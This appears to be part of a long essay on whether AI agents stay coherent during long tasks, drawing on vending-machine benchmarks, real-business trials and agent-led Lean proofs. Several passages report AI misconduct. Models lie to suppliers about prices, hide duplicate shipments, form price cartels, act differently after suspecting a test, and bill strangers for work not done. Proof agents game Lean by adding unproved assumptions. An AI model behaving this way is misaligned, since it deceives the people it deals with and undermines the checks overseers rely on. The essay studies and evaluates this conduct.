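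GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 at about an eighth of the running cost, as reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken both with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

These balances aren't directly comparable with the scores from 2025, because the new version runs longer and gives the agent better tools. But scores within the new version have also risen quickly. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, Grok 4.5 with $3,887 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537.

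An average can hide a disastrous run, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra's result as $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, without defining the margin beside the score. Suppose it is the standard error, which of the usual measures allows the most variation between runs. With five runs, no single run can lie more than four standard errors below the average, so the lowest possible result is:

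$15,515 − 4 × $1,074 ≈ $11,200

If the margin is a standard deviation instead, the worst run must have been even better. By the same calculation, the other models in the top ten in September 2026 all ended their worst runs with at least $2,100, about four times the starting money. So none of these models had a run like the one in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its business in the first weeks. Some could still have derailed late in the year with several thousand dollars in the bank.

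Andon Labs reports that this did not generally happen to the top models, which kept using their tools at a steady rate all year. In the 2025 test, by contrast, all the leading models used their tools much less after about day 120. Steady activity alone doesn't show that a model stayed coherent, since Claude 3.5 Haiku was busy every day while it threatened its supplier. But an agent that stays busy and also ends every run with more than $11,000 can't have spent much of the year in a loop.

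The final balance depends on commercial skill as well as coherence, though. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description by a research group that tracks AI progress, treats staying coherent and running the business profitably as a single ability. But the best models were also good at finding cheap suppliers or bargaining, which may explain part of the gap between first and tenth place.

### From meltdowns to deception

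Andon Labs' September report is mainly about dishonesty. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its standing policy was to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

In *Vending-Bench Arena*, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can trade or make agreements with one another. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

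All of this is poor evidence for premise 1, though it may be worrying for other reasons. An agent can understate every price on a list by the same fraction only if it has the real prices at hand and remembers its goal. An agent that writes a policy into its notes is trying to behave consistently. Opus 5.5's repeated refusals to collude are also what one would expect from an agent that sticks to its principles over many decisions.

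Models still have smaller lapses of memory, but these no longer seem to make their businesses fail. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number.

### A model that suspected a test

Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, came only twelfth in *Vending-Bench 2*, with $9,628. 新智元, summarising a post by Andon Labs, reports that the model recognised it was in a test and recalled the original paper, including that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went out of business, the model treated this as a possible trap. It also mistook customer complaints for test questions and raised doubts about whether the companies it was trading with were real.

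The model was partly right to be suspicious, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and demands for refunds. But the suspicion seems to have made it timid. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Its memory was also inadequate. According to 新智元, Andon Labs thinks that reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score.

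Only the memory problem would count as a loss of coherence, and the summary does not give enough detail to judge how much it hurt the result. The rest looks like a coherent response to a situation the model believed was artificial. The model also multiplied its money by nineteen in a year, so it had not lost track of its business.

The original paper has been public since February 2025, so newer models may have learned about the test during training, and some of the improvement in the other scores could come from knowing what to expect. Knowing about the test didn't obviously help Fable 5.2, but a less suspicious model might make better use of that knowledge.

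### Fifteen real businesses

In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, a test with real money and real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business also had a bank account, a debit card, a browser, email and a way to take payments. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't just get from a chatbot.

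After 77 hours all fifteen businesses had lost money. The smallest loss was $18 and the largest $503.

| | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said the model had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy, and that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

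Claude Fable 5.2 sold reports for building permits and programmes for funerals, among other things, but spent too much on advertising. Its funeral business took in $338 from two sales but made the largest loss of the fifteen businesses. Gemini 4 Neon needed the least human help, but promised customers things it did not yet have.

None of these faults is a loss of coherence in the sense used here. An agent that advertises too much for three days, or decides early on that it can't win, is pursuing its goal badly. An incoherent agent would forget what it was selling or contradict its own decisions. Promising products that don't exist might qualify if the agent had lost track of its stock, but it could equally have been overpromising to make sales.

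It is also doubtful whether a competent person would have made a profit. Faisal's only comparison with people is that about 4% of clicks on an advertisement typically lead to a sale in businesses run by people, compared with 1.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. If the model had matched the human rate with the same advertising, it would have made about 26 sales instead of 11. At the same average price, its revenue would have risen from $698 to roughly $1,640. Its five businesses lost a total of $1,013, so they would still have lost about $70 even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. A new business rarely earns back its start-up costs in three days, so a loss on MMM-Bench doesn't show whether the agent would have failed or just needed another month.

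Two experiments by Bottleneck Labs come closer to showing incoherence. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the company put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of an existing phone app for 24 hours. The agent made useful changes to the app but spent most of the day repeatedly searching for a way to reach new customers. It gained five users and no revenue. The repeated searching may have been looping, but a business with 61 users should be looking for customers, and the agent may have tried something different each time.

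The company then gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to pause for most of its time, and one, Muse, paused for more than 40 hours straight. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done.

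Qwen's plan was dishonest and hopeless, but its goal throughout was to make money. The sleeping is more ambiguous. It fits the definition of looping quite well if the agent has run out of ideas and keeps pausing with no event to wait for. But an agent that stops because it has concluded that every further action would lose money is being coherent, and an agent that reached the same conclusion in MMM-Bench won first place.

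### Longer runs with real customers

Andon Labs has several businesses that could provide more evidence than a three-day test. By August 2025, it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents decided what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge, and could pay Andon Labs' staff to help with orders and restocking. In April 2026, the company opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. It has since added a café in Stockholm, and its projects also include a radio station.

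PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that the café made a strong start in its first two weeks. But two weeks is too short to test premise 1, and curiosity about the AI manager probably brought in some of the customers. Even a year of sales figures wouldn't be enough, because human staff can quietly correct a wrong order or remind the agent about a delivery, making the business look more coherent than the agent is. A useful record would list what the agent forgot or repeated over several months, and how often a person stepped in.

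### Premise 1 after two years of vending machines

The vending-machine runs strongly support premise 1 for the models of early 2025. Every model tested had runs that derailed, usually over a mistake that checking again would have fixed. The same kind of job supports the opposite conclusion for the best models of late 2026, which run a harder version for a simulated year without stopping and make money even in their worst runs. The emails to the FBI are therefore outdated as evidence about current models.

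Losses in real businesses don't establish that models lose coherence over long tasks. The agents in MMM-Bench mostly showed poor commercial judgment, and a person might well have lost money over the same period. The sleeping agents are better evidence of lost coherence, but a reader would need to check their logs to know whether they were stuck or had given up for a reason.

Running a vending machine business is a limited test of coherence, however, because one day is much like the next. Each morning the agent can look up its balance, stock and new emails, and if it makes sensible decisions from those alone, it will probably do fairly well even if it remembers little of the previous month. A year of this may demand less coherence than a week of work on a large program, where one careless choice can spoil everything later built on it. In *CEO-Bench*, where decisions have delayed effects, most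 models still often went bankrupt, though perhaps because of bad forecasting rather than loss of coherence. Premise 1 therefore now needs to specify the kind of task as well as the model. For the best models, it is no longer true of routine work that an agent can pick up afresh each day.

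## Long projects, and how much help the models had

In a long project, later work builds on earlier work, so an agent can't start fresh each day as it can when running a vending machine. Agents often got stuck on such projects in 2025. In 2026, teams of agents finished two of the longest computer-checked proofs ever written, but they had a lot of help. Premise 2 depends on what that help did. If a good set-up can keep agents coherent, a poor one may be why earlier agents lost coherence.

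### Video games and a group chat

In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt to play *Pokémon Red*. The scaffold gave the model screenshots, buttons to press and a place to keep notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three of the game's eight badges, whereas the older Claude 3 Sonnet had never left the house where the game begins. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wandered around one cave for days. Some of its trouble came from misreading the blocky graphics rather than from losing coherence, and it often walked into walls as a result.

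Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game, in May 2025. Its scaffold gave it much more help, with a text description of the map and separate agents for finding routes, so the two runs don't show which model was more coherent. A fairer comparison came in August, when GPT-5, using a scaffold similar to o3's, finished *Pokémon Red* in about a third of the steps o3 had needed. Most of that difference probably came from the model, although part of it could reflect better vision rather than better coherence.

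The AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, gave several agents a computer each, a group chat and goals that took weeks. The first group started in April 2025 and raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. Members of the public could write in the chat, and they sometimes helped or distracted the agents. This makes the run weak evidence on premise 2, because an agent that returned to its goal may have done so only because a viewer reminded it.

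Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, bet from the start that agents should run for hours at a time. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the models were not good enough for this in Cognition's first year, but Claude Fable 5 now makes it practical. This suggests that the model was the bottleneck. But the source is a customer story from the company that sells the model, and Cognition has presumably improved its scaffold as well.

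### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995. Dozens of AI agents formalised the proof, which means they rewrote it in a language, Lean, that lets a computer check every step. They wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days.

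Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, chose the goal. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents divided the work into smaller statements, reviewed one another's statements and proved them. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to soon finish Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients of the proof. Mathematicians had also published a simplified version of Wiles's argument that the agents could follow.

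The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared record of what still needs proving. Peng's group at Columbia University had designed it. If the model stayed the same, the platform made the difference between failure and success.

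The timeline also shows agents repairing mistakes and revising plans without being told to. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) estimated to take a few days depended on a result that the project had estimated would take months. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about, before any agent had written a proof that relied on the lemma. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the staff that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled everything outside the platform, and a second, independent checker accepted it too.

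The finished proof is repetitive, however. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the timeline, Claude estimated that two in five statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The platform partly caused this repetition, because the agents proved each main statement in isolation, but a person writing the whole proof would probably have noticed it.

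Anthropic later repeated the job with less help. Martin (2026) reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model formalised the theorem in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering them. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier run, and their proof was a seventh as long. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. Otherwise the agents had no instructions on how to organise themselves. They used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work.

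But the new set-up also added some help. In the first run, the agents worked out the intermediate statements themselves. In the second, Anthropic gave them 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run. The scaffold also sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time left, about one every 90 minutes, each with encouragement to keep going. The newer model may no longer have needed Prove2Me, or it may have managed without the platform only because it had the milestones.

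Earlier trials of the second set-up also show how easily an observer could blame a model for a failure it didn't cause. While the agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

### Finite simple groups in 24 days

People contributed more to the other big formalisation, that of the theorem classifying the finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. The theorem lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles, totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that its engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days and produced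 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Axiom chose the goal, but accounts differ on who divided up the work. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) credits AxiomProver, the company's proving system, with splitting the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) reports that the company drew up this plan before the first agents started work. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues call it "the initial blueprint we gave the agents", so the staff at least supplied the starting plan, though they may have used AxiomProver to write it. The agents could divide tasks further and pass the pieces to one another. The project credits 31 human contributors.

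Axiom had to step in at least twice. Early on, agents kept adding unproved assumptions to statements and then proving the easier versions, which Lean accepted because the reasoning was valid. 机器之心 compares this to proving that a bridge can carry heavy lorries by assuming that its piers are strong enough. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that rested on such assumptions.

On 13 October, dozens of agents wrote code all day but completed only one milestone. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents could not easily tell how many important steps they had solved or how much remained. Axiom divided the tasks into smaller ones and required agents to explain how the small proofs would combine into the needed result. The episode is fairly good evidence of lost coherence, since the agents stayed busy while losing sight of the goal. It is also evidence that changing the set-up could restore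 coherence.

A third obstacle arose when the agents found a counterexample to a step in a proof from 1986. Axiom consulted two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. The key idea for getting round the problem came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976, which the agents used to construct and prove a new theorem. A human team would also have asked a specialist, so this help is weak evidence about the agents' coherence. No one can attribute the agents' behaviour to a particular model, because Axiom used a changing mix of models and has not named them.

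### How a scaffold keeps work on course

Prove2Me shows how a scaffold can hold a long project together. In simplified form, the work goes like this:

1. A person or an agent places the final theorem at the top of a shared graph, where every agent can look it up.
2. An agent splits the theorem into smaller statements and proves in Lean that the theorem follows from them.
3. Reviewing agents check that the new statements are true as written.
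4. Another agent asks the graph which unproved statements are ready to work on and picks one. It can start with an almost empty context window, because it needs only that statement and the results it may use.
5. The agent writes a proof and Lean checks it. If Lean rejects the proof, the agent tries again. If the statement is too hard, the agent splits it further.
6. Once every piece below a statement has a proof, the platform marks the statement as proved, and this continues up to the final theorem.

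With this arrangement, no agent has to remember 11 days of work. If an agent forgets everything halfway through a proof, it loses that proof, and another agent can take over the statement. Anthropic reports that the graph was particularly helpful against "memory degradation". Microsoft built a scaffold for programming agents on the same principle: "Don't preserve the agent. Preserve the work." Its agents take few resources to start and are safe to delete, because everything they need to remember stays in the project's files, where people can inspect it.

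A list of proved statements leaves out failed approaches, so agents may keep trying the same dead end. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system that also records failed attempts. A team led from Tsinghua University used it on parts of the same classification theorem. The longest run lasted 9.17 days and included hundreds of rounds of summarising. In the program-rebuilding experiment described earlier, repeated summarising gradually lost the rules, but an agent using FormaTheoria can recover the state of the project from the system's map of the proof. When the system meets something doubtful, it pauses and asks a person.

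The proof checker matters because even rare mistakes add up. The first Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each proof independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all of them were correct would be:

0.9999^29,511 ≈ 5%

Lean, a proof checker, almost eliminates the chance of an unnoticed logical error. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that a proof checker lets people break a problem into small pieces, solve them one at a time and combine the solutions, confident that each is correct.

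Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. It accepted the extra assumptions Axiom's agents made, the code they wrote on the day they stalled, and the lemma that appears in 300 files. So it prevents logical mistakes from compounding but does little to stop drift or looping. In these projects, people and reviewing agents had to deal with those problems.

Few other jobs have such a reliable checker. Programmers run tests, and Osmani (2026), in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, recommends that teams of programming agents use quality gates, which are checks that work must pass before it goes further. But a test catches only the faults its writer thought of. Business decisions are even harder to check, because a bad one may not affect the bank balance for months.

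Agents may also need prompting to keep working. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for when the model stops before finishing or becomes increasingly cautious. A model that needs such instructions relies on its set-up to some extent, even if the problems are minor and one sentence can fix them.

### Whether to judge the model or the whole system

People also use diaries, checklists and managers, so one answer to the objection is to judge the model and its aids as one system. Mathematicians have needed help and made mistakes on long proofs, and nobody takes this as evidence that they lacked general intelligence. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. Daniel Gorenstein acted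 as something like a project manager for the classification of finite simple groups. He proposed a 16-step plan in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but other mathematicians didn't close a remaining gap until 2004.

Many workplaces already treat agents this way. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that maintain a program day to day while people set the goals and review the output, which is roughly how a manager treats junior staff. Also, no language model can do a long task without a scaffold, so if "the model's own coherence" meant coherence without one, every model would fail by definition.

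The opposing view is that coherence supplied by a checker or a human director is not the model's own. A person who keeps a diary decides what to write in it and when to read it, but when the agents stalled, Axiom's staff noticed and divided up the tasks again, which the agents had failed to do themselves. An employee who needed this much direction might be very useful, but an employer would be right not to put them in charge of a project. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory of two of Prove2Me's creators, credits the platform with having "made it possible" for Claude to produce the Fermat proof.

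The second view seems right about decisions but too strict about tools. If agents write the notes, divide the work and decide when to consult the checker, the resulting coherence is largely theirs, just as a person's is when they use a diary. They don't deserve credit for coherence that comes from someone else deciding what they should do next. The agents therefore deserve most of the credit for the coherence of the first Fermat run, but in the classification project they share it with people. However, following a known proof is easier than planning a new one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' result (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

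It would help if more projects recorded how much direction people gave. *Clawristotle*, a formalisation of a theorem in physics from March 2026, counts 229 human prompts and more than 27,200 turns by the AI over ten days. That is about 23 prompts a day, or one for every 119 turns. Even this count can mislead, because some messages, such as encouragement, may change nothing, while one that points out a mistake may save a week of work.

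Most announcements of mathematical results by AI don't include such a record. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a new test motivated partly by the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that nobody can tell how much people steered these projects. The test gives each model the same 68 open problems, a fixed scaffold, a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other AIs solved none. These scores aren't evidence of incoherence, since a perfectly coherent agent might still find the problems too hard. But the fixed scaffold lets readers compare models without wondering who helped them.

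### Removing one support at a time

A better way to find out which abilities are the model's own is to remove one support at a time, keeping the task and budget the same, and see how the agents fail. For example, if they drift without a task list, they were relying on the list to keep track of the goal. If their errors compound without a proof checker, they are bad at finding their own mistakes.

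Nobody has done this for a project as large as the Fermat proof, but existing results cover parts of it.

| Support to remove | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Prove2Me's shared graph | Agents lost track of the first Fermat project without it. A newer model managed with an ordinary database and a list of milestones. |
| A researcher who sets priorities | The team of 1,000 agents finished without one. |
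| Milestones | Agents wrote their own in the first Fermat run. Axiom's agents stalled until staff made their tasks smaller. |
| Reviewing agents | They caught several false statements in the first Fermat run, but there was no run without them for comparison. |
| Proof checker | Both Fermat runs and the classification project used one throughout. |
| Full history | Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often when summaries replaced its history. |

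One comparison suggests that an elaborate scaffold sometimes saves money without enabling an agent to solve more problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the most capable of several agents solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same problems but cost more on the hardest ones. But both agents had Lean, and a problem that costs a few hundred dollars to solve is a much smaller job than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem.

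Anthropic changed the model, the number of agents and the milestones at the same time in the second Fermat run, so it isn't a clean test of removing help. Andon Labs' newer vending-machine test has a similar problem because it gave agents better planning tools than the original did.

Removing supports one at a time can also make each one look unnecessary. An agent with both notes and a full history may do well after losing either one, because it can rely on the other, so researchers would need to remove some supports together. If an agent loses its task list and writes a new one, that should count in the model's favour. The 1,000 agents did something like this when they used a general-purpose database to keep track of their work.

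The evidence supports premise 2 for the first Fermat attempts, with the qualification that better tools fixed the problem. Those agents couldn't keep track of a large project until a well-designed platform took over much of the record-keeping. A person in the same position would probably have started a list. By November, a newer model could keep its own records, so this weakness seems to have shrunk. No one has tested whether that model could also have set its own milestones, or noticed its mistakes without Lean. A useful next experiment would be to give the same 1,000 agents only the final theorem, and then a project of similar size in a field that has no proof checker.

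## Whether sustained goal pursuit is part of general intelligence

Premise 3 depends on what general intelligence is, and researchers have defined it in several ways. A model might do any one-hour job as well as a skilled adult but lose track of a job's purpose when it works on that job for a week. Such a model would be generally intelligent under some definitions but not others.

### What the definitions imply

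After surveying some 70 definitions of intelligence, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a job. V is the total reward, up to a fixed limit, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The formula adds up the agent's results over all environments that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

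Long tasks may carry a lot of weight in the measure because a task can be long and still be simple to describe, like pressing the same button every morning for a year. The imagined model would score lower than one that was equally good for the first hour and never got lost. How much lower depends on when each environment gives rewards. Total reward is limited, so the rewards in an endless task must eventually become negligible, but this could happen after a minute or after a century. The measure can rank the imagined model below a more persistent one, but it can't settle whether the model is generally intelligent because it sets no threshold for general intelligence. No one can calculate the score either, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges this by calling the measure purely theoretical.

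The formal set-up also leaves out much of what makes long jobs hard. Its agent chooses each action using the complete history of what it has seen and done, and receives a signal at every step of how well it is doing. Agents built on language models often work from a summary of that history, and most jobs provide no such signal.

Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, such as planning and learning, and decline to list the abilities that make it up. On this view, sustained goal pursuit is what achieving a long-term goal involves, rather than a separate component of intelligence.

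*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. To reach Competent AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The levels are defined without regard to how long a task takes, so whether the imagined model qualifies depends on how one counts tasks. Suppose a list contains 85 tasks that take an hour and 15 that take a 40-hour week, and the model passes only the hour-long ones. It then passes 85% of the tasks, which is clearly "most", but those tasks make up only 85 of the 685 hours of work, or about 12%.

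Morris and colleagues want the list to include tasks that people value in real life. They see merit in a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. But a model could fail every task of this kind and still be a Competent AGI if the list had enough short tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, worth 10% each, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and a system needs 100% to be an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored 0% for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day and applying a formatting rule agreed during the week.

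The imagined model fails this test if it gets lost because it can't store what it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a form of "amnesia" and argue that a large context window only hides the problem, and stops working when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated information. But their list of abilities includes planning, which they define as devising a sequence of actions, and doesn't include carrying out the plan. A model that wrote excellent plans and remembered them perfectly could therefore score 100% even if it never followed one for more than a day.

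Equal weights cause another problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with no long-term memory can still earn 9 points for processing speed, and doubts that such a system could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, warning that a total score can hide a crucial weakness and recommending that all ten scores be published.

The score of zero for memory may also be out of date. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), systems that save information in one session and read it in the next are now common. The paper leaves open whether general intelligence requires the kind of continuity people have or whether stored memories could replace it.

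*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, comes closest to stating premise 3. One of its ten faculties is executive functions, which include setting and maintaining goals. Elsewhere it lists sustained attention, noticing one's own errors, and prospective memory (remembering to do something when the time comes). It proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It says that a system that lagged behind people in even one faculty would clearly fail to match the generality of human intelligence.

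The imagined model should therefore fail, but only if the tests last long enough to expose its weakness and the scoring doesn't hide it. Averaging could hide it, because goal maintenance is one of six abilities within executive functions. A model that beat 90% of people on the other five and nobody on goal maintenance would have an average percentile of 75, above the median. Burnell and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores. They also say researchers still need to show how weakness in a faculty affects real work.

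Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, included duration in his definition of AGI. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* per task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at answering questions about a short text, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a start-up. The imagined model is close to being a one-hour AGI but is not a one-month AGI. The time limit applies only to the experts, so a model that took a year to do an hour's work could still be a one-hour AGI.

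Rating an AI system by how long its tasks would take a human expert is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, and it fits the way measured task horizons have grown. But it treats all month-long tasks alike. Summarising an enormous book and inventing a new kind of instrument might both take an expert a month, yet a model might be able to summarise the book years before it could invent the instrument.

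### Plans, neglected goals and unfinished errands

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a reason to think that keeping to a goal is more than a useful habit. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people make plans, rather than deciding what to do at each moment, because they have little time to think and need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. Someone who decides on Monday to fly to Rome on Friday can book a hotel on Tuesday without reconsidering the trip. This works only if people work out the steps their plans require and don't reopen those plans without a good reason.

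On this account, an agent that can pursue what it wants now but can't commit itself to future actions lacks an important kind of rationality. The AI agent that ran Anthropic's office shop had this problem. It announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Bratman is writing about rational agency, however, not intelligence. His argument also depends on the agent's limits, since an agent that could review everything it knew and work out the best action at every moment would need plans much less. Language models are far from able to do this. An agent working from a summary of its earlier work can't rethink the whole job at every step, so it needs stable plans for roughly the reasons people do.

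Psychologists have found a more direct link between goal pursuit and intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the common factor behind this is called *g*, for general intelligence. In *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) studied goal neglect, in which a person understands a requirement but fails to act on it. Volunteers watched pairs of characters flash up side by side and read out the letters from one side. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign showed which side to watch next. Some people ignored the sign, although they could explain afterwards what it meant. Among healthy volunteers, these were mostly people with low scores on a test of *g*. Patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, often ignored it too.

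This result suggests that keeping a goal active is closely related to what intelligence tests measure. But each trial lasted only seconds, and a correlation across people doesn't show that one ability is part of the other. The result also may not apply to AI, because training could produce a model that solves test problems very well and still neglects its goals.

*Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three patients with nearly this combination. Head injuries had damaged the front of their brains, but all three had at least normal scores on tests of intelligence, language and perception. The researchers sent them to a shopping street with a list of simple errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, being at a certain place at a certain time and finding out a few facts. They also had to follow rules, such as entering a shop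 only to buy something. In another test, the patients had 15 minutes to do some work on each of six easy tasks.

The patients did badly on both tests. They could do the individual tasks but typically spent too long on one and neglected the others. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor motivation and poor memory for the instructions as explanations, and concluded that the patients had trouble returning to an intention after a delay when nothing around them prompted them to.

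These patients are the best human comparison for an agent that does each step well but fails at the whole job. They also failed within half an hour, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from having to switch between tasks unprompted than from how long the work lasts.

However, whether their intelligence was intact depends on the test. Conventional IQ tests partly measure knowledge that people acquired before their injury. In *Fluid Intelligence after Frontal Lobe Lesions* (1995), Duncan, Burgess and Emslie tested three frontal-lobe patients with high conventional IQs on unfamiliar abstract puzzles, which depend less on knowledge. The patients scored more than 20 points lower on the puzzles than on the conventional tests. So some of what looks like a separate problem with goals may be a loss of general problem-solving ability that conventional tests miss.

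That seems to be only part of the explanation. *Executive Function and Fluid Intelligence after Frontal Lobe Lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) compared patients with healthy people who were equally good at such puzzles. The groups no longer differed on some tests of planning and control, but they still differed on a test in which people had to divide their time between several simple hotel-management tasks, much like the six tasks Shallice and Burgess used. Managing several goals over time therefore overlaps with general intelligence as psychologists measure it, but people with the same level of general intelligence can differ in how well they do it.

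### Amnesia, undisplayed ability and character

People with severe amnesia can't keep a project going for a week without help, but people don't usually conclude that they lack intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with epilepsy, who afterwards could barely form new long-term memories. *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that he scored 112 on an IQ test two years after the surgery, which is above average. He once remembered the number 584 for 15 minutes by inventing a memory scheme. Soon after his attention shifted, he forgot both the number and the scheme.

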